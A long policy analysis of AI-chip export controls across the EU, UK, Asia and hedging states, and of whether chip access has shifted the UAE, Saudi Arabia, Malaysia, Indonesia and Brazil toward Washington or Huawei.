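EU export controls apply to nearly every destination. A standing authorization, EU001, covers many shipments to nine partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but it covers none of the countries balancing between the United States and China. A dealer in Frankfurt therefore normally needs a German license to send an H200 server to Mumbai, although the same shipment does not require a U.S. license. Each of the 27 member states decides whether to grant its own licenses, so they may treat the same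 export differently even though they share a control list.

Few AI chips originate in Europe, so the EU's controls matter mainly for resale. They can also cover goods in transit through the EU and deals that European brokers arrange between other countries, so a smuggler who moved from Singapore to Rotterdam would be breaking local law.

A common list also protects small states from pressure. The Netherlands restricted sales of ASML's chipmaking machines to China after the United States pressed it to do so, and Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports that the Commission wants to keep individual members from facing such pressure alone. Governments can still go further than the common list. Each can require a license for items on another member's national list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use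 control lists* (2026) explains.

The 500 series also extends beyond the EU, because Norway copies the EU list into its own regulations. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicted that Norway would adopt the November changes.

### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The United Kingdom introduced its own controls on emerging technologies in 2024 and replaced them with 500-series entries on December 16, 2025. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* mentions new British controls on electronics, chipmaking equipment and special materials. The government wanted to avoid a gap between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, where EU rules on goods still apply. AI chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more are therefore probably also on the British list, though Britain would have to update it again to match the EU's extension of November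 2026.

Japan has mainly restricted chipmaking equipment. In July 2023 it began requiring export licenses for 23 types, which made it much harder for Chinese factories to replace the American machines they could no longer buy. This focus suits Japan's position in the supply chain, because companies such as Tokyo Electron sell equipment worldwide, while Japan designs few leading AI accelerators.

South Korea has been more cautious about going beyond the regimes' lists. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China and make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The control on selling that memory to China is an American rule from December 2024, which applies to Korean factories because they use American technology.

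Taiwan makes most of the AI chips. It belongs to none of the regimes, largely because few governments recognize it as a state, but it models its dual-use list on the EU's. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to sell them controlled goods. This measure directly targeted the two companies, and AI chips were one of several things they might want. Taiwan could eventually add the EU's chip entries to its dual-use list, which would matter more than the same change anywhere else.

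The United States has tried to reward governments that adopt matching controls. In September 2024 BIS imposed license requirements on quantum computers, certain chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers and technology for an advanced type of transistor. At the same time it created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters send one of these items without a license to any country BIS lists as having an equivalent control on that item. Japan and the United Kingdom were among the first to qualify. South Korea did not, and its government soon began working on controls that would get it onto the list.

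This bargain does not cover AI chips, because the exception does not apply to entries 3A090 and 4A090. Even if Malaysia copied the American chip rules word for word, its companies would still need licenses. Adopting the rules would help only in case-by-case review, where officials could give them as little weight as they liked. A published exception would be a much clearer incentive to adopt them.

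### Which hedging states belong

Wassenaar is one of four main regimes. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, the Australia Group chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group nuclear goods. All four leave licensing to national governments. The Australia Group (2026), for example, stresses that its participants keep sovereign control over their licensing and enforcement.

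| Country | Wassenaar | Missile Technology Control Regime | Australia Group | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| UAE | No | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No | No |
| Indonesia | No | No | No | No |
| Thailand | No | No | No | No |

Countries outside the regimes can still have export controls. Wassenaar publishes its lists for anyone to use, and its secretariat holds regular talks with 45 partner countries. Singapore and Malaysia base much of their strategic goods lists on the regimes' work, but they had no part in writing those controls and have no access to members' exchanges about refused sales.

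BIS also uses regime membership to define some columns of the American Country Groups, leaving out a few members the United States does not trust. Column A:1 covers the Wassenaar members except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. A:2 covers the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime except Russia, and A:4 covers the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group except Russia, China and Belarus.

Placement in A:5 or A:6 depends more on American judgment, and regime membership used to weigh heavily in that judgment. BIS moved India into A:5 in 2018, after India had joined three of the four regimes. Singapore, which belongs to none of them, has long been in A:6, which has less generous terms. The UAE went straight into A:5 in July 2026, although it isn't listed in any of the groups based on regime membership.

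BIS said that the UAE runs a good control system and is a close military partner, which could be true of a country outside the regimes. Membership is a poor test anyway, as Russia shows, but the admission process lets other governments examine a country's laws. The United States relied on its own assessment of the UAE. India spent years changing its control lists to match those of groups it wanted to join. Indonesia or Saudi Arabia might reasonably conclude from the two cases that a defense partnership and a large investment program are a quicker way into A:5.

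Other supplier states can reach different conclusions about the same country. In June 2026 the United Kingdom extended an open license for many dual-use goods to Singapore. National Law Review's *The UK’s New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026) reports that officials reviewed past applications and found they had consistently approved exports there and seen little risk. Five months later, BIS named Singapore as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The decisions are compatible, since the British one covers a wide range of goods and the American one covers only AI chips and servers. They also used different evidence. The British record of approved applications shows that officials were satisfied before the sale, but it gives little information about where the goods went afterward.

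### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. The UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. Some hedging states therefore belong to an American technology grouping that China cannot join, which Wassenaar alone would not have achieved.

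The declaration creates no duty to control exports, so a government could sign it without changing its customs law. Its signatories share the aim of protecting sensitive technology from countries of concern, but they have no common list of goods, no obligation to require licenses and no procedure for refusing a sale.

Signing Pax Silica has not reliably changed how Washington treats a country's chip purchases either. Singapore was a founding signatory but was still placed on the November 2026 list. The UAE was promoted six months after joining, but BIS's published reasons refer to the bilateral AI framework of May 2025 and do not mention Pax Silica. India did not need a license for its purchases before it joined and still does not.

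The binding promises are in bilateral agreements, such as the recent trade deals that BIS says require partners to align with American export controls. This makes Pax Silica attractive to a hedging government, because signing it signals friendship with Washington and leaves the government free to buy from Beijing. By Lim and Cooper's stricter definition of hedging, a signature that commits a government to so little would hardly count as alignment. Pax Silica may still be useful, because officials who meet regularly about minerals and data centers can also share information about suspicious buyers, and a later agreement could add binding obligations.

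### Can the United States manage alone?

The current market gives supporters of unilateral control a strong argument. Nvidia and AMD are American, and the foreign direct product rule also covers most of their foreign competitors, probably including any start-up in Seoul or London that designs a powerful accelerator. Acting alone, the United States can change a threshold in a day, without persuading the 41 other governments in Wassenaar. Russia has blocked Wassenaar for more than four years, and BIS has rewritten its chip rules several times in that period.

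History supports the opposite argument. India built the Param supercomputer when it could not get the Cray it wanted, and ordinary computers soon exceeded the speed threshold in the 1997 supercomputer law.

Chipmaking tools provide a more recent test. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced tools to China, although Dutch and Japanese companies made competing or complementary machines. Japan's controls came nine months later and the main Dutch ones nearly eleven, and Chinese factories bought machines in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose to 29% in 2023 and to about half in the first half of 2024. Many of those machines were for older kinds of chips that nobody wanted to restrict, and some were late deliveries of earlier orders, so the figures overstate how much these sales undermined the American controls. But they show how quickly a buyer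 turns to other suppliers, and why American officials approached the Dutch and Japanese governments about tools when they had not felt the need to do so about AI chips.

Both sides are right about different goods. Unilateral control works for AI chips now because nearly every good alternative also depends on American technology. It will weaken as suppliers appear that the United States cannot control in practice, which for now are Chinese. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export law, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. BIS could punish a Malaysian data center that installed Ascend chips, but it cannot stop Huawei from shipping them.

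The speed of this weakening depends a good deal on the allies' tool controls. If Japan and the Netherlands keep their best machines out of China, Chinese companies will find it harder to make enough good chips to export. The US government therefore has a strong interest in cooperating on tools if it wants to keep licensing chips without its allies. Heavy-handed use of the foreign direct product rule works against that interest, because it gives equipment makers in allied countries a reason to replace American parts.

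Singapore will not enforce unilateral controls, which already weakens them regardless of rival suppliers. If Singapore's own list clearly covered AI chips, sending them abroad without a permit would itself be an offense, and prosecutors would not have to build a fraud case as they did against Aperia. If Malaysia's list covered them too, Malaysia would no longer have to rely on its catch-all section. Both countries are used to taking their entries from lists written by others. The EU's chip entries may be the easiest for a hedging state to copy because they are public, use the American formula and come from a body that neither Beijing nor Kuala Lumpur regards as an arm of Washington.

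## Whether access to chips changes a country's alignment

American officials who favor selling chips to hedging states hope that a country running its AI on American hardware will move closer to Washington and away from Beijing. So far, the prospect of chips has changed how some companies behave, above all G42, but there is little sign that it has changed how governments deal with China. The record is short, though, because G42 received its first chips under the new approvals only in May 2026.

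### The arguments over supply and refusal

The case for supplying chips has four steps:

1. A government that wants AI will buy chips from somebody.
2. If it buys American chips, its engineers write software for them, and switching later means rewriting that software and retraining staff.
3. The money and electricity it commits to American chips are not available for Chinese ones, so Huawei loses the market.
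4. Because the government needs new American chips every few years, it avoids anything that might end the supply, including closer technology and military ties with China.

The Middle East Institute relies mostly on the second and third steps and also expects American companies to serve customers in Asia and Africa from the Gulf. According to the Bangkok Post's *Malaysia backtracks on Huawei AI deal*, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States had limited time to do this because Huawei was catching up.

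The case against supply starts from the same sale:

1. Once the chips are installed, the country has computing power that the United States cannot easily take back.
2. Washington usually asks the buyer to keep its chips away from China, and seldom asks the whole country to give up its Chinese ties.
3. American companies and investors come to depend on the site, so punishing the host becomes expensive for Washington.
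4. The host gains capacity and bargaining power while its relations with China stay as they were.

Just Security argues along these lines, predicting that the July 2026 rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy.

Both sides accept that a sale creates dependence, but they disagree about whether the buyer or the seller would lose more if the trade ended. The fourth step of the case for supply seems the weakest. Chinese AI companies relied on Nvidia chips for years before the 2022 controls, and this did not bring China closer to the United States.

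People also disagree about what a country would do if the United States refused to sell it chips. Some expect a buyer with no good alternative to change its behavior to get them, while others expect it to turn to Huawei, in which case the United States would lose both the sale and its influence. Nvidia took the second view in 2025, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Trump planeja revogar restrições a chips de IA criadas por Biden*.

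### The UAE before and after chip access

The November 2025 approval is a convenient dividing line for the UAE, although Microsoft already had licenses for its own data centers there.

| | Before November 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese telecom equipment | Both national operators used Huawei as a 5G supplier from 2019 | BIS did not make its removal a condition of the July 2026 promotion |
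| Military contacts with China | Ordered Chinese training jets in 2022; held joint air exercises in Xinjiang in August 2023 and July 2024 | No visible concessions on relations with China, according to Just Security |
| Military cooperation with the United States | Became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 | Supported the United States in the war with Iran |

The UAE has refused to give up Huawei for American technology before. The first Trump administration agreed to sell it F-35 fighter jets, but American officials later worried that Huawei's network could expose the aircraft's secrets. In December 2021, the UAE ordered 80 French Rafale fighters, and later that month it suspended the F-35 talks, complaining about the conditions.

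American pressure had more effect at a port near Abu Dhabi. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that work on a suspected Chinese military site there had stopped after American officials objected. In April 2023, however, the Washington Post reported that leaked intelligence documents described new activity at the site.

G42's removal of Chinese equipment went further than anything the government did about the 5G networks. One likely reason is that the UAE could buy a good fighter from France but could not buy anything comparable to Nvidia's best chips. Replacing one company's servers is also much easier than replacing a national telephone network. G42's break with China did not extend to the armed forces, which held the joint exercise in July 2024, five months after G42 said its technology fund had sold its Chinese investments.

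The best evidence that the UAE has moved closer to Washington is its part in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS says the UAE played a "key role" but does not describe what it did. Hope of more chips may have encouraged the Emiratis, but they also had much older reasons to oppose Iran, which was firing missiles at them. Siding with the United States against Iran is also fairly weak evidence of what the UAE would do in a dispute over China.

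Emirati money is also going to countries other than the United States and China. Just Security notes that MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral. One would expect this from a government that wants to avoid depending on any single supplier, including the United States.

### Humain and Huawei

Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, reportedly told American officials in 2025 that it would not buy Huawei equipment. The Commerce Department has not published Humain's security requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether this promise is binding. The promise was also easier to make than G42's, because Humain was launched only in May 2025 and had no long-standing ties to Chinese suppliers to cut.

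Other Saudi companies have offered similar assurances. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned technology manufacturer, told Bloomberg that the company would divest from China if Washington asked. But Huawei had opened a cloud data center region in Riyadh in September 2023. The kingdom can therefore keep one company acceptable to American officials while others continue to work with Chinese suppliers. This arrangement may be good enough for chip security if the companies really are separate, but it is weak evidence of national alignment.

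Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips, about 6% of the 600,000 over three years that Humain had publicly discussed. As long as most of its order is unfilled, Humain has a strong reason to avoid Huawei, whatever the Saudi government thinks about China.

### Malaysia's Huawei project

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. Her office retracted the remarks the next day without explanation. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Teo's office referred questions to Skyvast, the Malaysian company working with Huawei, according to CNA's *Malaysia minister retracts remarks on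 Huawei AI deal amid US-China tech rivalry*.

Sacks cited the announcement as proof that the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time". But the caps in that rule never took effect, and Malaysian companies could still buy Nvidia chips without a license, so if Malaysia turned to Huawei because of American restrictions, it was reacting to ones it expected.

The retraction may show that American pressure works. Six days before the announcement, BIS had issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes the guidance as prohibiting anyone, American or foreign, from using, selling, financing or servicing these chips. BIS soon removed the phrase "anywhere in the world" from its warning during a dispute with Beijing, but a Malaysian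 buyer would still have faced legal risk. The administration was also considering new chip controls on Malaysia, according to a source in Folha de Pernambuco's report.

A less dramatic explanation is that the minister announced a private company's plan as if it were a finished government project. Huawei's denial supports this reading. The project was also small. If the 3,000 units were 910C chips, they would have matched about 2,400 H100s in rated performance, while Megaspeed alone was importing tens of thousands of Nvidia processors into the country.

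### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

BIS imposed a license requirement on five countries in November 2026, and the responses give a first indication of how hedging governments react when chips become harder to get. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia offered some cooperation. Brazil was less receptive, and one of its state companies is negotiating to buy Huawei chips.

**Malaysia** treats access to chips as separate from its wider foreign relations. "We will comply," its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the South China Morning Post that observing American conditions "will not preclude our decision to work with the Chinese", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties*. The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026) reports that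 he finds Beijing easier to deal with than Washington. His government has joined the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation and is also open to joining the American-led Pax Silica.

Malaysia has more at stake than chips. Its exports to the United States came to 233 billion ringgit last year, and its trade minister cited the need to protect them as a reason to cooperate, according to Lowyat.NET's *Anwar*. The direct cost of the chip rule looks modest by comparison. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in the worst case, which assumes six months of disruption to data centers and the postponement of a quarter of current construction.

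Singapore offered the most cooperation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knew exactly how data centers there were using advanced chips and could help American officials check, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. American officials had already checked Megaspeed on site in June 2025. The day after BIS announced the rule, a Singaporean minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

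Indonesia first defended its position. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the country was a friend of the United States and had "consistently positioned" itself as "a nonaligned country", according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later, she asked data center operators to identify their customers and what they used the computing power for. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) lists this as one of three steps, along with forming a common position among ministries and holding talks with Washington. By then, server makers had reportedly told Indonesian buyers that their orders could not ship.

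**Brazil** set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule was not a ban. Officials did not rule out contesting it but acknowledged how much influence Washington has because it controls the supply of chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. A software industry association complained that the exemption for American-owned companies would disadvantage Brazilian ones.

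In early December, Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* reported that Serpro, the state company that runs many federal computer systems, was negotiating to install Huawei's Ascend chips. The dates do not fit the explanation that a refusal drove Serpro to Huawei, because it tested the chips in November 2025, a year before the rule. In August 2026, the government announced a computing center with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek, in a package meant to reduce dependence on American technology, according to Correio Braziliense's *União anuncia pacote de R$ 2,2 bilhões para ampliar soberania digital* (2026). At the time, Brazilian companies could still buy Nvidia chips without a license.

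Brazil is therefore better evidence against the argument that supplying American chips keeps Huawei out than for the argument that refusing to supply them is dangerous. Huawei entered the market even though Brazil had had open access to American chips for years. But it has not taken over the market, since Serpro plans to keep buying from Nvidia and to test chips from two more manufacturers.

Beijing may also punish companies that follow American rules. Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* cites a Chinese warning from May 2025 that applying the American restrictions on Huawei chips could break China's law against foreign sanctions. A data center operator in Johor could then face American penalties for keeping its Chinese customers or Chinese penalties for dropping them.

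### How many chips Huawei can supply

A country's threat to buy from Huawei is credible only if Huawei can supply the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The estimate accounts for memory that Huawei stockpiled or bought from smugglers, and for its use of slower kinds as substitutes.

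The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates a similar share, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though it generously assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei's target for its main new model, the Ascend 950PR, was about 750,000 chips.

Huawei rates the 950PR at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. The target can then be compared with Gulf orders:

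| | Total TPP |
|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, Huawei's target for 2026 | 6 billion |
| A tenth of that, if Huawei exported so many | 0.6 billion |
| 35,000 Blackwell chips, G42's approval of November 2025 | 1.26 billion |
| 500,000 Blackwell chips, enough for a one-gigawatt site | 18 billion |

If Huawei exported a tenth of these chips, its total exports would be less than half of what the Commerce Department approved for G42 in one decision. Filling a one-gigawatt site would take three years of production at the target rate. Huawei also has Chinese customers to serve first. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand and had few foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

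The shortage matters much less for small orders. Huawei could supply Serpro or a Malaysian ministry with a few thousand chips without much effect on its Chinese customers, and Beijing might think the publicity worth it. Huawei has looked at Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets and said in June that it was considering Latin America. The warning that buyers refused American chips will go to Huawei is thus fairly convincing for a government agency that needs one cluster, but hardly convincing for Abu Dhabi, at least for now.

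Foreign buyers have published little about how well the chips work. Serpro called its test results favorable but has released no performance figures. The test was partly meant to estimate the cost of adapting Serpro's systems, because most AI software relies on Nvidia's programming tools and Huawei uses its own. Xu admits that Ascend chips are slower than imported ones, though he says the software problem is easing. Adapting one popular model to run on Ascend may be manageable, but moving a research laboratory's years of custom code is much harder.

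Huawei can also serve foreign customers without exporting chips. On November 30, 2026, it began selling them cloud access to clusters of its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). This would suit a start-up in Jakarta better than a ministry that has to keep its data in the country. The service also draws on the same limited supply of chips.

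### Why the cases prove little about cause

Countries that get American chips easily tend to be closer to Washington, but this would be true even if chips had no effect on alignment, because Washington prefers to sell to its friends. The UAE became a Major Defense Partner 14 months before the approval for G42. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026), it is the only member of its new country group outside the multilateral control regimes. Its move into that group therefore looks like a reward for things it had already done.

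The same problem affects restrictions. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the US government listed Brazil because of its fast-growing data center industry and Huawei's cloud business there. If Brazil buys more from Huawei in 2027, critics will blame the license requirement, although Huawei's presence was one reason the US imposed it.

Chips are also rarely the only benefit at stake. The United Arab Emirates got military cooperation and a large investment partnership along with them, and Malaysia is protecting its access to the American market for all its goods. These cases therefore don't show what chips alone would have achieved.

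More convincing evidence would be a government giving up something that Beijing values, soon after an offer or threat about chips and without another obvious reason. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers and investments comes closest. It was costly and happened while the company was negotiating with American officials about access to chips. But the reward also included a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, and the change was only in one company's purchasing and investments. It is reasonable to conclude that Washington can use chips to obtain specific, checkable concessions from companies that badly want the chips. There is much less evidence that chips bring a whole country over to the American side.

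### War damage and a change of government

Data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were among Iran's first targets in the 2026 war. According to Just Security, Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles again hit its sites in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI and its partners' data center campus in Abu Dhabi.

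Before the war, a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months to connect in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. A Just Security analysis modeled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, which the analysis calls fairly conservative, a data center in the UAE earns less than one in the United States.

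The strikes complicate both arguments about alignment. Hosting American companies made the Gulf states more attractive targets, a danger that the case for supplying chips does not account for. Some of their leaders may conclude that they need more American protection, and others that they should make their ties to the United States less visible. Damage also makes chips harder to track, because an operator could report a few hundred stolen processors as destroyed, and an inspector sorting through a burned hall would struggle to prove otherwise.

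A host government could also turn away from the United States, or fall. American law would still apply to the chips, but a hostile government would ignore it. There is a precedent in Iran, where the Shah's government received 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s and the revolutionary government that replaced his in 1979 kept them. The United States cut off spare parts, yet Iran flew some of the aircraft against Iraq in the 1980s and kept a few in service for decades.

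AI chips would probably stay usable with less outside help than a fighter jet needs, but they lose their relative value sooner. A new government that seized 500,000 Blackwell chips would have formidable computing power for several years before the chips became outdated. It would also need engineers to run them. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, so many might leave before the government could put the chips to work.
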